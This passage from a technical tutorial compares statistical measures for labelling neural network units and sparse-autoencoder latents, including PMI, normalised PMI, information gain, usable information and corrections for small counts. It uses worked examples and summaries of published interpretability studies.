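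Kopf, Bommer and colleagues (2024), in *CoSy*, object to this kind of test more generally. The annotators see only the images that activate a neuron most, so agreement with them shows that a label fits those images, but not that it describes what the neuron does on other inputs.

Hernandez and colleagues also tested MILAN's neuron labels in an editing experiment. They trained a classifier on ten kinds of object, with the correct class name written in the corner of half the training images. Its accuracy was 69.9 per cent on test images without misleading text and 58.8 per cent on those with a random class name in the corner. They then found the neurons whose labels contained "text", "word" or "letter" and deleted them in order, starting with those that mattered least to ordinary accuracy. Deleting 13 of them raised accuracy on the misleading images by 4.9 percentage points, while applying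 the same procedure to all neurons, regardless of label, gained less than one point. They used the misleading images to decide when to stop deleting; without doing so, the gain was 3.1 points. The labels had evidently picked out neurons that respond to text, though deleting them recovered less than half of the lost accuracy.

### What the weight trades away

The running example illustrates the effect of λ. The first probability is P(concept | unit fires) and the second is P(concept).

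| Weight λ | A: conceals information | B: asks a question | D: rare surname | Highest score |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---|
| 0 | −3.3 | −0.3 | −6.1 | B |
| 0.2 | −1.1 | 0.1 | −3.1 | B |
| 0.6 | 3.3 | 1.1 | 3.0 | A |
| 1 | 7.6 | 2.0 | 9.0 | D |

Questions score highest at weights up to about 0.35, concealment from there to about 0.67, and the surname above that. The unit's "best" name therefore depends on the weight, and the formula provides no basis for choosing one. An analyst also can't simply reuse a value that worked elsewhere. MILAN's weight of 0.2 suits probabilities of whole phrases, which behave differently from the frequencies of concepts in a corpus.

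A weight λ below 1 also changes the score of a concept that is independent of the unit, from 0 to (1 − λ) log P(concept). This score is close to zero for a very common concept and strongly negative for a rare one. If every passage is in English, "is written in English" scores 0 at any weight. It ranks below all three concepts under full PMI, but at a weight of 0.2 it ranks above concealment and just below questions. Lowering the weight improves fluency and reduces attention to rare concepts, but it also weakens the protection against generic labels that was the reason for using PMI.

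### CLIP-Dissect: weighted PMI without training

*CLIP-Dissect* (Oikarinen and Weng, 2022) calculates weighted PMI for vision neurons without collecting descriptions or training a model. It uses CLIP, an existing model trained on pairs of images and texts, which turns an image or a text into a vector. The inner product of an image's vector and a text's vector indicates how well the two match.

For each image *x* in the probe dataset, the method takes the inner product with every concept on a list, usually 20,000 common English words. It then rescales the results into probabilities that add up to one over the list, which gives p(*t* | *x*) for each concept *t*. For a neuron whose 28 most activating images form the set *B*, the probability for the whole set is the product

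p(*t* | *B*) = p(*t* | *x*₁) × p(*t* | *x*₂) × … × p(*t* | *x*₂₈)

Oikarinen and Weng interpret this product as the probability that all 28 images have the concept. For the baseline p(*t*), they average the product over all neurons in the layer. The weight λ is 0.6.

Because the formula multiplies, one odd image can sink a good label. A word with a probability of 0.5 on 27 images and 0.0001 on the last gets a smaller product than a word with 0.4 on all 28. It is also unclear why the set should contain 28 images for every neuron. Their preferred version, SoftWPMI, treats membership of the set as uncertain. An image that belongs to it with probability *q* contributes the factor

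1 + *q* (p(*t* | *x*) − 1)

in place of p(*t* | *x*). The value of *q* falls from 0.998 for the most activating image to 0.97 for the hundredth, and is zero for all others. The factor can never be smaller than 1 − *q*, so the hundredth image can shrink the product by a factor of 33 at most, however badly the word fits it.

SoftWPMI uses a weight of 1, the full PMI correction. In the output layer of an ImageNet classifier, where each neuron's correct label is the name of its class, it labelled 95 per cent of neurons correctly, compared with 87 per cent for the ordinary weighted version. Oikarinen and Weng chose the ordinary version's settings because they worked best on this layer, so the 87 per cent may overstate how well it works.

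With the full correction, PMI also has an upper limit here, because the average that forms p(*t*) includes the neuron's own images. This makes p(*t*) at least p(*t* | *B*) divided by the number of neurons in the layer, so PMI cannot exceed 11 bits in a layer of 2,048 neurons. A word can score close to that limit while fitting the neuron's images poorly, provided it fits every other neuron's images much worse. A weight below 1 reduces this risk because a poor fit then lowers the score.

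CLIP's probabilities also differ from frequencies in a table of counts because CLIP gives a concept some probability even when no image shows it. Oikarinen and Weng ran the method with CIFAR-100, a probe dataset that contains no dogs or birds, and it still gave the correct breed for 46 of 118 neurons that detect dog breeds and the correct species for 22 of 59 that detect birds. It identified one neuron as a detector of little blue herons from pictures of dolphins and dinosaurs. In a table of counts, "heron" would have a frequency of zero and its PMI would be undefined. CLIP spreads its probability over the words on the list, so "heron" can score highest by matching slightly better than the others. This helps when the probe dataset has gaps, but a high score is not evidence that the concept appeared in any image.

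### Normalised PMI

Another response to the moving ceiling is to divide by it. In 2009 Gerlof Bouma proposed normalised PMI, or NPMI, for finding word combinations:

NPMI = PMI / −log₂ P(concept, unit fires)

Normalized PMI equals 1 when the unit and the concept only occur together, equals 0 when they are independent, and approaches −1 when they never occur together. Perfect detectors of questions and of concealment both score 1, although their PMI values are 2.3 and 11.0 bits, respectively.

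| | A: conceals information | B: asks a question | D: rare surname |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| PMI (bits) | 7.6 | 2.0 | 9.0 |
| −log₂ of the joint probability | 12.3 | 9.3 | 15.0 |
| NPMI | 0.62 | 0.22 | 0.60 |

Normalised PMI ranks concealment slightly above the surname and questions far below both. The surname had the highest PMI, the maximum possible for a unit that fires this often, but it drops to second after normalisation because most of the unit's firings occur without it.

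NPMI makes perfect scores comparable, but imperfect ones still depend on how common the concept is. Suppose a unit fires on half of a concept's occurrences, and half of its firings are on that concept. Its NPMI is 0.40 if the concept is as common as questions are here, and 0.83 if it is as rare as concealment. PMI², which squares the joint probability inside PMI's logarithm, avoids this problem. It equals the logarithm of P(concept | unit fires) × P(unit fires | concept), so it depends only on those two rates. It gives the order A, D, B in the example, but it has no fixed value for independence.

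Normalising PMI does not correct for small samples. A unit that fires once in 100,000 passages, on the only passage with some property, has an NPMI of exactly 1 with that property.

### Correlated latents in text data

PMI can also compare two units with each other. *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (Jiang, Sun et al., 2026), a toolkit first released in December 2025, uses SAE latents to search collections of text for properties that unexpectedly occur together. A "reader" model, Llama 3.3 70B, processes each document, and an SAE with 65,536 latents records which latents are active. Each latent has a machine-written label, so it works as a ready-made yes-or-no question about the document. The toolkit calculates NPMI for pairs of latents and keeps those with high scores but dissimilar labels. The label filter removes uninteresting pairs such as "dog" and "pet".

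As an alternative to NPMI, they considered conditional occurrence, the larger of P(*i* | *j*) and P(*j* | *i*) for latents *i* and *j*. It is easier to interpret and can express a one-way relation, but it does not adjust for how common each latent is. If one latent is active in 90 per cent of documents, any unrelated latent will have a conditional occurrence of about 0.9 with it, while their NPMI will be close to zero. In a sample of a million pairs, many more had a high conditional occurrence than a high NPMI, which made a useful cut-off for conditional occurrence harder to set.

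NPMI misses some relations that an analyst might care about. In a sample of internet comments, 90 per cent of those with profanity expressed strong disapproval or contempt, but only 8 per cent of the disapproving comments contained profanity. The conditional occurrence for this pair is 0.90, but its NPMI is 0.41, below the cut-off of 0.6 that Jiang and colleagues used as an example for such data.

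To test the search, they planted correlations by adding ten machine-written texts to 990 ordinary ones. The planted texts combined, for example, Croatian with emojis or the rules of baseball with slang. The search recovered the planted pairs. A language model that read the texts and listed correlations found them only some of the time, and its answers changed when the texts were shuffled. In a larger collection, where 0.5 per cent of the texts were planted, the model found the pairing of Croatian with emojis in two of ten batches.

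On real data, the search linked offensive language in internet comments with mentions of race, gender and religion. In the Pile, a large collection of training text, it linked question-and-answer formats with software, and biographies with lists of categories. Those pairs reflected pages from StackExchange and Wikipedia, two of the collection's main sources. To check such results, Jiang and colleagues relabelled the latents in each pair, had a language model judge which documents had the two properties, and recalculated NPMI. Pairs from the search generally scored higher on this check than pairs proposed by a language model or a topic model. Some high scores are trivial because two latents with different labels can respond to the same word. The toolkit also filters out those pairs.

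The most useful finding came from data used to fine-tune Tulu-3, an open language model. In 10,000 examples, latents for mathematics, lists and LaTeX formatting in the prompt co-occurred with a latent for "hope" in the response. The examples where they co-occurred were mathematics problems whose answers contained the words "I hope it is correct". A correlation in the training data does not show that the model learned it, so Jiang and colleagues wrote new prompts and varied their features. Tulu-3 produced the phrase, especially when a problem had several parts and a named character, and sometimes for coding problems of that form. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which comes from the same base model, never did. The phrase had entered the data through a formatting instruction to the model that generated the examples.

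## Information gain and usable information

PMI scores one cell of the table at a time, so three passages are enough to give D (the rare surname) the highest score in the example. Information gain takes in all 100,000 passages. It is the average fall in uncertainty about the concept when the analyst learns whether the unit fired:

information gain = H(concept) − H(concept | unit)

H(concept) is the entropy before the analyst looks at the unit. The conditional entropy, H(concept | unit), is the entropy that remains afterwards, averaged over passages where the unit fires and passages where it is silent, with each group weighted by its number of passages.

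For A (concealing information), the entropy starts at 0.0062 bits. It falls to 0.0040 bits if the unit does not fire and rises to 0.47 bits if the unit fires, because an analyst who was almost certain that the passage concealed nothing must now allow a 10 per cent chance that it does. Firing is rare, so the average entropy after observing the unit is 0.0049 bits, and the information gain is 0.0013 bits. A single observation can make the analyst less certain, but the average entropy after an observation is never higher than the entropy before it.

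### The average of PMI

Both entropies are averages over the four cells of the table, and subtracting one from the other leaves

information gain = Σ P(concept, unit) × log₂ [ P(concept | unit) / P(concept) ]

where the sum runs over the four combinations of present or absent with firing or silent. The logarithm is the PMI of each cell, so information gain is PMI averaged over the whole table. PMI is the same in both directions, and so is its average: the unit tells the analyst as much about the concept as the concept does about the unit. For this reason the usual name is mutual information.

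The table below multiplies the PMI of each cell by the number of passages in it. Dividing the total by 100,000 gives the gain.

| Bits (rounded) | A: conceals information | B: asks a question | D: rare surname |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Unit fires, concept present | 152.9 | 320.0 | 26.9 |
| Unit fires, concept absent | −27.2 | −80.0 | −4.3 |
| Unit silent, concept present | −22.0 | −172.6 | 0 |
| Unit silent, concept absent | 28.7 | 173.3 | 4.3 |
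| Total | 132.3 | 240.7 | 26.9 |
| Information gain per passage | 0.0013 | 0.0024 | 0.0003 |

Questions now come first and the surname last, which is the PMI ranking reversed.

### Why both rankings are correct

PMI measures how surprising a coincidence is, while information gain also accounts for how often it happens. The unit coincides with the surname only three times, at 9.0 bits each, and with a question 160 times, at 2 bits each.

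The shortest record of which of the 100,000 passages made the unit fire takes about 2,080 bits if its reader knows nothing else about them. If the reader already knows which passages ask a question, that saves about 241 bits. Knowing which passages conceal information saves 132, and knowing where the surname occurs saves 27. Questions are the best single clue to this unit's behaviour, but they account for little of it.

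Information gain therefore favours common concepts, much as PMI favours rare ones. A perfect concealment detector would have a gain of only 0.0062 bits, because there is so little uncertainty about concealment to remove. A unit that fires on half of all passages is a very weak question detector if 24 per cent of those passages ask a question and 16 per cent of the rest do, yet its gain is 0.0073 bits.

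The score also doesn't show the direction of an association. A unit that fires on every passage except questions has the same gain, 0.72 bits, as one that fires only on questions. An analyst who ranks concepts by gain has to check the table to see whether the unit fires more or less often when a concept is present.

Dividing the gain by an entropy turns it into a share, and the choice of entropy changes the ranking again.

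| | A: conceals information | B: asks a question | D: rare surname |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Share of uncertainty about the unit removed | 6.4% | 11.6% | 1.3% |
| Share of uncertainty about the concept removed | 21% | 0.3% | 55% |

The upper row is suited to explaining the unit, and the lower row to using the unit to find the concept. The surname is first again in the lower row.

### Conditional gain and redundancy

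One concept seldom explains a unit, so the analyst may want to know what another would add. The conditional information gain is the fall in uncertainty from a second concept when the first is already known:

gain from C₂ given C₁ = H(unit | C₁) − H(unit | C₁, C₂)

Suppose 18,000 of the 20,000 questions end in a question mark and no other passage contains one. The unit fires on 144 of the 18,000 and on 16 of the 2,000 questions without a mark, which is 0.8 per cent of each group. On its own, "contains a question mark" has a gain of 0.0020 bits, more than concealment. But once the analyst knows whether a passage asks a question, the mark makes no difference to the chance of firing, so its conditional gain is zero and it is redundant. If the analyst starts with the mark instead, it contributes 0.0020 bits and "asks a question" adds 0.0004. The total is 0.0024 bits in either order.

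The second concept can also provide more information once the first is known than it does alone, which is called synergy. For example, two independent properties might each be present in half the passages, with a unit that fires when exactly one of them is present. Each property alone has a gain of zero, because the unit fires half the time whether or not that property is present. Once one property is known, the other determines whether the unit fires, so its gain is one bit. An analyst who ranks concepts one at a time would discard both because neither has any gain alone.

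### Information pursuit

Conditional gain can also determine which questions a classifier uses. Information pursuit, which Donald Geman and Bruno Jedynak introduced in 1996 for tracking roads in satellite images, starts with the question that has the highest information gain about the target, then repeatedly selects the one with the highest gain given the answers so far. *Interpretable by Design* (Chattopadhyay, Slocum and colleagues, 2022) adapts this method to build classifiers that people can follow. The user supplies a list of readable yes-or-no questions, and the prediction depends only on the answers to those selected. The questions can be about visible features, words, or the activation of neurons that detect particular concepts.

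The method is greedy because finding the shortest sequence of questions is computationally intractable in general. In the idealised case where every possible yes-or-no question about the answer is available and the input fully determines the answer, the greedy method needs on average at most one more question than the best strategy. Nobody has proved a comparable bound for a fixed list of readable questions.

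Decision trees use the same criterion but estimate each gain from the training examples that match the replies so far. After ten or fifteen questions, hardly any such examples are left. Chattopadhyay and colleagues instead train a joint generative model of all the replies and the answer, and calculate the gains from that.

One test of the method used photographs of 200 bird species and 312 questions about features such as beak shape. For a great crested flycatcher, five replies (among them a yellow belly but no yellow throat) left four likely species. A question about the breast removed two of them, a question about the back removed another, and after nine questions the classifier was 99 per cent confident. On average it asked 14.7 questions and was right 76.73 per cent of the time. Using all 312 replies raised accuracy only to 76.80 per cent, while an ordinary decision tree reached 68.80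 per cent. Even with ideal questions, separating 200 equally common species would take at least 7.6 questions on average.

The best published network for the task, which could use anything in the image, was 82.70 per cent accurate, so the readable questions miss some useful information. The chain of questions also doesn't explain how the neural network that supplies the replies decides from the photograph whether, for example, the belly is yellow.

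Explanations get long when the concepts are rare. When each question was whether a news headline and its short description contained a given word from a list of 1,000, the method asked about 199 of the words before it named the topic. A text contained only 8.6 of the 1,000 words on average, so nearly every answer was "no", and a "no" about a rare word removes very little uncertainty.

The generative model is slow to use and hard to train on complex data. *Variational Information Pursuit for Interpretable Predictions* (Chattopadhyay, Chan and colleagues, 2023) replaces it with two networks trained together. One picks the next question, and the other makes the prediction from the replies. They are trained to bring the prediction as close as possible to what the full input would support, and an ideal solution provably picks the question with the highest gain every time. On images of handwritten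 digits, choosing a question took 0.11 seconds instead of 47.

They also tested it on simulated patients, each with one of 200 diseases. After 20 questions about symptoms, the method diagnosed 68.1 per cent correctly, compared with 55.6 per cent for a method built on a generative model and 54.8 per cent for one trained by reinforcement learning. On two small medical datasets, with about 500 training cases each, the generative method was slightly better. *Conformal Information Pursuit for Interactively Guiding Large Language Models* (2025) applies the approach to language models, where the entropies have to come from the model's own probabilities.

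### Information that a reader can use

Mutual information does not depend on how hard the information is to extract. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, illustrate this with encrypted messages intercepted from an enemy. The messages have high mutual information with the enemy's plans, since unlimited computation would decrypt them, but they are useless to anyone who cannot decrypt them.

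The same problem arises inside a network. Each layer is a function of the input, and by the data processing inequality, no function of the input can have more mutual information with a concept than the input itself. By this measure, the raw text is at least as informative about concealment as any layer of the model, and no processing step can add information. Yet people train networks because the later layers make such properties easier to extract.

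Xu and colleagues' remedy is to specify the reader. Let V be a class of models, such as all linear classifiers, that predict *Y* from *X*. The usable information, or V-information, is

I_V(*X* → *Y*) = H_V(*Y*) − H_V(*Y* | *X*)

Here H_V(*Y* | *X*) is the lowest average surprise that any model in V can achieve when given *X*, where surprise is −log₂ of the probability the model assigns to the true value of *Y*. H_V(*Y*) is the lowest average surprise that any model in V can achieve without *X*. V must allow a model to ignore its input, which ensures that usable information is never negative.

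If V contains every possible function, usable information equals mutual information. If V contains linear models with normally distributed errors of fixed variance, it is proportional to R², the share of variance that a linear regression explains. Unlike mutual information, usable information can increase when data is processed, as when a message is decrypted, so it violates the data processing inequality. The usable information that one variable provides about another can also differ from the amount in the reverse direction, because some functions are easy to compute but very hard to reverse.

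The class of readers does not affect the score for a unit that either fires or does not fire. Any reader that can assign one probability to concealment when the unit fires and another when it does not will extract the full 0.0013 bits. The class matters when the analyst keeps the unit's exact value or uses many units together.

### What changes with the class

Suppose a neuron's value is −1 a quarter of the time, +1 a quarter of the time and otherwise 0, and a concept is present whenever the value is not 0. The mutual information between the value and the concept is 1 bit. A logistic regression on the value extracts none of it, because −1 and +1 are equally common and a linear rule cannot separate both from 0. If the regression also receives the square of the value, it can extract the whole bit. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) makes the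 general point that a representation can hold a lot of information in a tangled form but little that a given predictor can use.

Enlarging the class of readers can lower either of the two entropies but cannot raise them. Their difference could in principle shrink if the larger class were also better at predicting *Y* with no input. This rarely happens for a yes-or-no concept, because almost any model can learn how common the concept is. The entropy with no input then stays fixed, so usable information is at least as high for the larger class as for the smaller one.

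An estimate of usable information means little unless the class of probes is reported with it. Linear probes are a natural choice for studying a network, because the next layer also begins by taking weighted sums. A more powerful probe may compute the concept from information that the network never combines. With any class, the estimate describes what a trained probe can extract, which the network may not use.

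Ethayarajh, Choi and Swayamdipta (2021), in *Understanding Dataset Difficulty with V-Usable Information*, add a score for single examples, which stands to usable information as PMI does to mutual information:

PVI(*x* → *y*) = log₂ *g*′[*x*](*y*) − log₂ *g*[∅](*y*)

Calculating pointwise V-information requires fine-tuning a model twice, once on inputs with their labels (*g*′) and once on the labels with an empty input (*g*). The score for a held-out example is the log probability of its correct label under *g*′ minus that under *g*. The average score over the held-out set estimates the usable information.

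A negative score means that the model gave the label a lower probability with the input than without it, which can be a sign that the label is wrong. In a dataset of sentences marked as grammatical or not, "Cynthia chewed" was labelled "ungrammatical" and scored −3.5 bits, so the model gave that label about one eleventh of the probability it gave without the sentence. The sentence is arguably grammatical, and Ethayarajh and colleagues judged several other low scorers to be mislabelled too. This check is useful for concepts as rare as concealment, where a few wrong labels can outnumber the real cases.

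A dataset of posts marked as hate speech, offensive or neither provides a real example of conditional gain. The text held 0.724 bits about the label that BERT, a widely used language model, could use. Deleting everything except words from a list of 50 potentially offensive ones left 0.490 bits. These words were informative almost entirely in their own right, rather than because they reveal that a post is negative in tone, since they still added 0.482 bits when BERT already had the post's sentiment. A detector trained on such data can do well by matching words but miss hatred expressed politely.

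The estimates of usable information depended on how long the models were trained. On a dataset of sentence pairs, the usable information that four language models could extract had dropped to its lowest level by the tenth pass through the training data, while accuracy had fallen only slightly. The models assigned lower probability to the correct labels long before they began to predict the wrong ones.

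### Bias in the estimated average

All the gains calculated for the example are plug-in estimates, which tend to overstate information gain. *A Tutorial for Information Theory in Neuroscience* explains intuitively that information cannot be negative, so when the true value is zero, random noise in the frequencies can only push the estimate up.

Bâ (2026), in *Bias-Corrected Estimators for Joint Entropy, Conditional Entropy, and Mutual Information*, derives the size of the error from a classical result about entropy. The plug-in entropy of a variable with *r* categories is too low by about (*r* − 1)/(2*N*) on average, in units based on natural logarithms. Mutual information is H(*X*) + H(*Y*) − H(*X*, *Y*). The joint table of an *r*-category and an *s*-category variable has *rs* cells, so its entropy has the largest shortfall, and the formula subtracts it. What remains, converted to bits,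 is an upward bias of about

(*r* − 1)(*s* − 1) / (2*N* ln 2)

For two yes-or-no variables, this is 0.000007 bits at *N* = 100,000, which is half a per cent of the gain for concealment and about 3 per cent of the gain for the surname. At *N* = 1,000 it is 0.0007 bits, which is more than half the gain for concealment and well over twice the gain for the surname.

The simple correction is to subtract the bias, as *Ranking by Dependence* (2012) also does when it compares pairs of variables. But the formula assumes that every cell of the table contains a reasonable number of observations. A random sample of 1,000 passages would contain, on average, only 0.5 passages that conceal information, and about 61 per cent of such samples would contain none. For those samples, the estimated gain would be exactly zero, and subtracting 0.0007 would make it negative, which a true gain cannot be.

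With all 100,000 passages, chance variation is a bigger problem than bias. By the usual large-sample approximation, the gains for questions and for concealment each have a standard error of about 0.0003 bits, roughly 40 times the bias. The estimates are fairly reliable for ranking the two gains, but not for calculating their ratio. Correcting for bias doesn't reduce this variation, because the correction subtracts the same amount from the estimate in every sample.

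Conditional gains need more data, because every added concept multiplies the number of cells. *Sampling bias corrections for discrete and Gaussian partial information decompositions* examined methods that split the information from two sources into redundant and synergistic parts, and found that synergy had the larger bias. In simulations, two standard corrections worked well once there were more than four samples for each cell of the joint table. For a unit and two yes-or-no concepts, that threshold would be 32 passages, which is far too few for a concept found in one passage in 2,000, because the threshold doesn't account for how unevenly the data fill the cells.

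### Concepts with many values

Information gain is also biased toward concepts with many possible values. In the extreme case, the "concept" is the passage's serial number. The number explains nothing about the unit, but it identifies the passage and therefore whether the unit fired. Its gain is thus the unit's entire entropy, 0.0208 bits, which is nearly nine times the gain for questions.

*Mutual information and the encoding of contingency tables* (2024) describes the same failure when comparing ways of grouping objects. If every object has a group to itself, mutual information reaches its maximum whatever the true grouping is. This happens because the ordinary formula leaves out the bits needed to communicate the table that links one grouping to the other, and here that table contains the entire true grouping. Counting those bits lowers the score to about zero.

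Designers of decision trees have long known that information gain favours concepts with many values, and their standard remedy is the gain ratio, which divides the gain by the entropy of the concept. The serial number has an entropy of 16.6 bits, so its ratio is only 0.1 per cent. But the gain ratio is the same measure as the share of uncertainty about the concept in the earlier table, which ranks the surname first at 55 per cent, so this correction restores the preference for rare concepts.

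The variable with many values can also come from the network. Twenty latents that are each either active or inactive can form about a million patterns, ten times the number of passages in the example. *Intrinsic Information-Theoretic Analysis of ReLU Nets* (2026) measures how much the pattern of active neurons in a network reveals about the correct label. When nearly every input has a unique pattern, the plug-in estimate rises to the full entropy of the labels, whether or not the network has learned anything. Standard bias corrections do not fix this. The paper recommends reporting the number of distinct patterns divided by the number of inputs so readers can detect the problem. It also merges patterns under which the network computes nearly the same function.

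Another option is to make stronger assumptions. *Mutual Information in High-Dimensional Neural Coding* (2026) estimates information in recordings of 100 to 10,000 brain cells by assuming the cells are independent given the stimulus. SAE latents that duplicate one another would violate that assumption.

### Continuous activations and neural estimators

When both variables are continuous and have many dimensions, such as the full activations of two layers, mutual information cannot be computed from a table of counts. *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information* (McAllester and Stratos, 2018) proves a limit on what any method can guarantee in this case. If a method uses *N* samples to produce a lower bound on mutual information that holds with 99 per cent confidence for every possible distribution, that bound will almost never exceed 2 ln *N* + 5 nats.

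The proof relies on values too rare to occur twice in the sample. A sample without repeats looks the same whether the source has infinitely many rare values or a number proportional to *N*². The second source's entropy grows only with ln *N*, so a cautious method has to allow for an entropy that low.

With 100,000 samples, the limit is about 40 bits. This does not prevent scoring a yes-or-no concept, whose information cannot exceed 1 bit however complicated the activations are. But without further assumptions, no estimate from that many samples can guarantee that two layers share hundreds of bits.

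Many researchers estimate such quantities by training a neural network to distinguish true pairs of *X* and *Y* from mismatched ones. The better the network does this, the higher the estimate. Abdelaleem, Martini and Nemenman (2025), in *Accurate Estimation of Mutual Information in High Dimensional Data*, tested these estimators on synthetic data with known true values. Estimates from InfoNCE, a popular method, cannot exceed the logarithm of the number of pairs it compares at a time, which is 7 bits for 128 pairs. Another method, SMILE, gave estimates far above a true value of 8 bits, and more data made them worse.

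Success in estimating mutual information depended on how simple the relation between the variables was. In one test, each variable had 500 dimensions but only 10 hidden factors linked them, and a few hundred samples were enough to recover the true 4 bits. When 500 hidden factors carried the same 4 bits, even 100,000 samples were not enough.

Abdelaleem and colleagues therefore propose a test that an analyst can run without knowing the true value. The analyst splits the data into more and more subsets, tracks how the estimate changes as the subsets shrink, and extrapolates to unlimited data. If the trend is not close to a straight line, the analyst reports that estimation failed. On pairs of distorted images showing the same handwritten digit, where the true value is about 3.3 bits, the procedure gave 3.13 ± 0.12 bits from 16,384 pairs.

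In their experiments on photographs, the amount of information found depended heavily on the model used to extract it. When estimators were trained from scratch on pairs of noisy images, their estimates were still rising at around 100,000 samples. When the images were first passed through a network already trained to recognise such images, the estimates levelled off quickly.

Usable information makes that dependence explicit, and Xu and colleagues show that the error of its estimate can be bounded. The bound typically shrinks with the square root of the number of samples and is tighter for simpler classes of readers, but it is too loose for effects as small as those in the example. For questions at *N* = 100,000, the bound at 95 per cent confidence is about 0.04 bits even without the part that depends on the complexity of the class, while the gain is 0.0024 bits.

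## Errors from small counts

The relative standard error of a count of rare, independent events is about one over the square root of the count. The support count of 160 for B (asking a question) is therefore uncertain by about 8 per cent, the 20 for A (concealing information) by about 22 per cent, and the 3 for D (the rare surname) by about 58 per cent. More text shrinks these errors, but it also brings in new concepts that occur only a few times.

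Small counts are normal in language data. Moore, in *On Log-Likelihood-Ratios and the Significance of Rare Events*, examined 500,000 English sentences from the Canadian parliamentary record and their French counterparts. About 19.5 million English-French word pairs appeared together more often than chance would predict. Of these, 62 per cent appeared together only once and 88 per cent at most five times. Dunning (1993), in *Accurate Methods for the Statistics of Surprise and Coincidence*, found "winter", "meat" and "headache" fewer than five times each in half a million words of Reuters news. For the same reason, *SynthSAEBench* by default gives its synthetic features frequencies that follow a power law, so a few features are common and many are rare.

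### Why the logarithm is biased

The enrichment ratio is the support count divided by the count expected under independence. If the totals are fixed, the expected count is constant, so errors in the support count average out in the ratio but not in its logarithm.

If a concept is as rare as A but unrelated to the unit, with 50 occurrences and 200 firings among 100,000 passages, the expected support is 0.1. In about nine datasets out of ten, the unit never fires on the concept and the enrichment ratio is 0. In nearly all the others, it fires on the concept once and the ratio is 10. The average ratio is 1, which is correct. But the PMI is undefined when there is no overlap and 3.3 bits when there is one. An analyst who drops the undefined values will therefore find only positive scores for a pair with no association, all of them above Church and Hanks's rough threshold of 3 bits.

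The table gives the average error for several levels of expected support, which now includes the effect of any real association. The calculation assumes that the support count follows a Poisson distribution, the usual approximation for rare coincidences.

| Expected support | Datasets with zero support | Average ratio, relative to the true one | Average error in PMI after dropping zeros (bits) |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
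| 0.1 | 90% | 1 | +3.4 |
| 1 | 37% | 1 | +0.5 |
| 3 | 5% | 1 | −0.1 |
| 20 | 0% | 1 | −0.04 |

Dropping the zeros raises the average estimate, while the curvature of the logarithm lowers it, because a count that is two too low changes the logarithm more than one that is two too high. These effects cancel at an expected support of about 2. Above that, the bias is small, but individual estimates still vary widely. With an expected support of 3, the count will be 1 in about 15 per cent of datasets, which makes the PMI 1.6 bits too low, and 6 or more in about 8 per cent, which makes it at least 1 bit too high.

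### The enrichment ceiling

Suppose a concept occurs *m* times among *N* passages and the unit fires every time. The support count is then also *m*, and

enrichment = (*m* / firings) / (*m* / *N*) = *N* / firings

This limit does not depend on the number of occurrences. The surname, which is at the limit, would still have an enrichment of 500 if it had occurred 29 times instead of three, but the evidence would be far stronger. A unit that fires on only half of such passages has a one-in-eight chance of firing on all three, but only about a one-in-540-million chance of firing on all 29.

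*Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026), which examines what passing a test establishes about a candidate discovery, ran into this ceiling with real latents. It trained SAEs on two small Pythia language models, using WikiText-2, and looked for the token most closely tied to each latent. Ranking latents by how often they fired didn't help because "the" was the top token for every latent at the head of the list. Ranking them by enrichment (which the paper calls a likelihood ratio) favored latents with rare top tokens. The top tokens of the twelve "most selective" latents occurred only 3 to 29 times in held-out text, too few for the planned experiments. The paper then required a token to occur at least 60 times before scoring it.

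The maximum enrichment also differs between latents. A latent that fires on 20 passages can reach an enrichment of 5,000, and one that fires on a single passage reaches 100,000 with any concept found only in that passage. Sorting a large set of latents by enrichment therefore tends to put rarely firing latents at the top, paired with rare concepts.

Pearson's chi-squared statistic, a standard measure of association in a table of counts, has a similar maximum. It reaches this maximum, the sample size, whenever two events occur only together. Dunning calculated it for neighbouring words in 31,777 words of text from a Swiss bank. Eighteen pairs tied for the highest score, 31,777, and 17 of them, including "wood pulp", "window frames" and the misspelt "sees posibilities", occurred only once.

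### Occurrences that cluster

A minimum of 60 occurrences gives little protection if they all come from one article. *Null Controls* selected 600 latents for its experiments, then excluded 191 because their concepts were missing or too rare in the part of the text reserved for testing. For 118 of these, the concept was the token "send" in the name "Townsend". It occurred 140 times in the part used for scoring, more than twice the minimum, but always in the same article, and it never occurred in the test part.

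The Townsend article supplied at least 47 of the 240 sequences used for scoring. The problem was not visible in the latents' scores, since the median enrichment was 52.6 for the latents set aside and 55.4 for those that could be tested. It was detectable because the paper had split the corpus into three contiguous blocks, each with different articles. If the paper had shuffled the sequences first, pieces of the Townsend article would probably have landed in every part, and the token would have looked well supported in all of them.

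Statisticians describe the loss from clustering by an effective sample size, the number of independent observations that would give an estimate the same standard error. For *n* occurrences in groups of *m*, it is

*n* / [1 + (*m* − 1)ρ]

where ρ is the correlation between the unit's responses to two occurrences in the same group. If ρ is 0, every occurrence counts in full. If ρ is 1, each group counts as a single observation.

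Suppose the 50 passages that conceal information come from ten documents with five passages each, and ρ is 0.5. The effective sample size is about 17. Adding passages from the same ten documents could never raise it above 20, but adding documents could. The 140 occurrences of "send" form a single group, so their effective sample size is about 9 if ρ is 0.1 and about 2 if ρ is 0.5. An analyst cannot estimate ρ from one article, so it is safer to set a minimum for both the number of documents and the number of occurrences.

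### Minimum counts

The simplest remedy is to require a minimum count. A minimum of 60, or the cut-off of 100 that Knauer and colleagues used, would remove both concealment and the surname, whether or not the unit detects them.

The choice of count also matters. Church and Hanks require more than five joint occurrences, which sets a minimum on the support count. A pair with an expected support of 3 would pass that rule in only about 8 per cent of datasets, and in those its enrichment would be 2.2 times too high on average, because only samples with unusually high support pass. A minimum on the concept's total count, like the 60 in *Null Controls*, does not select for high support in this way, since the total does not depend on whether the unit fired.

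Neither rule changes the ranking of the concepts that remain. *Fightin' Words* (Monroe, Colaresi and Quinn, 2008), a study of how to find words that distinguish political parties, illustrates this with a published list of baby names that best signify highly educated parents. A name had to appear at least ten times to qualify, and Monroe and colleagues suspect that the top names, such as Lucienne and Dov, each appeared ten times or barely more. Raising the minimum to 100 would put names with barely more than 100 appearances at the top.

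### Pseudocounts

Another common remedy is to add a small number, usually 0.5, to every cell of the table. This removes the zeros that make a ratio infinite or its logarithm undefined. The surname's odds ratio becomes

(3.5 × 99,800.5) / (197.5 × 0.5) ≈ 3,540

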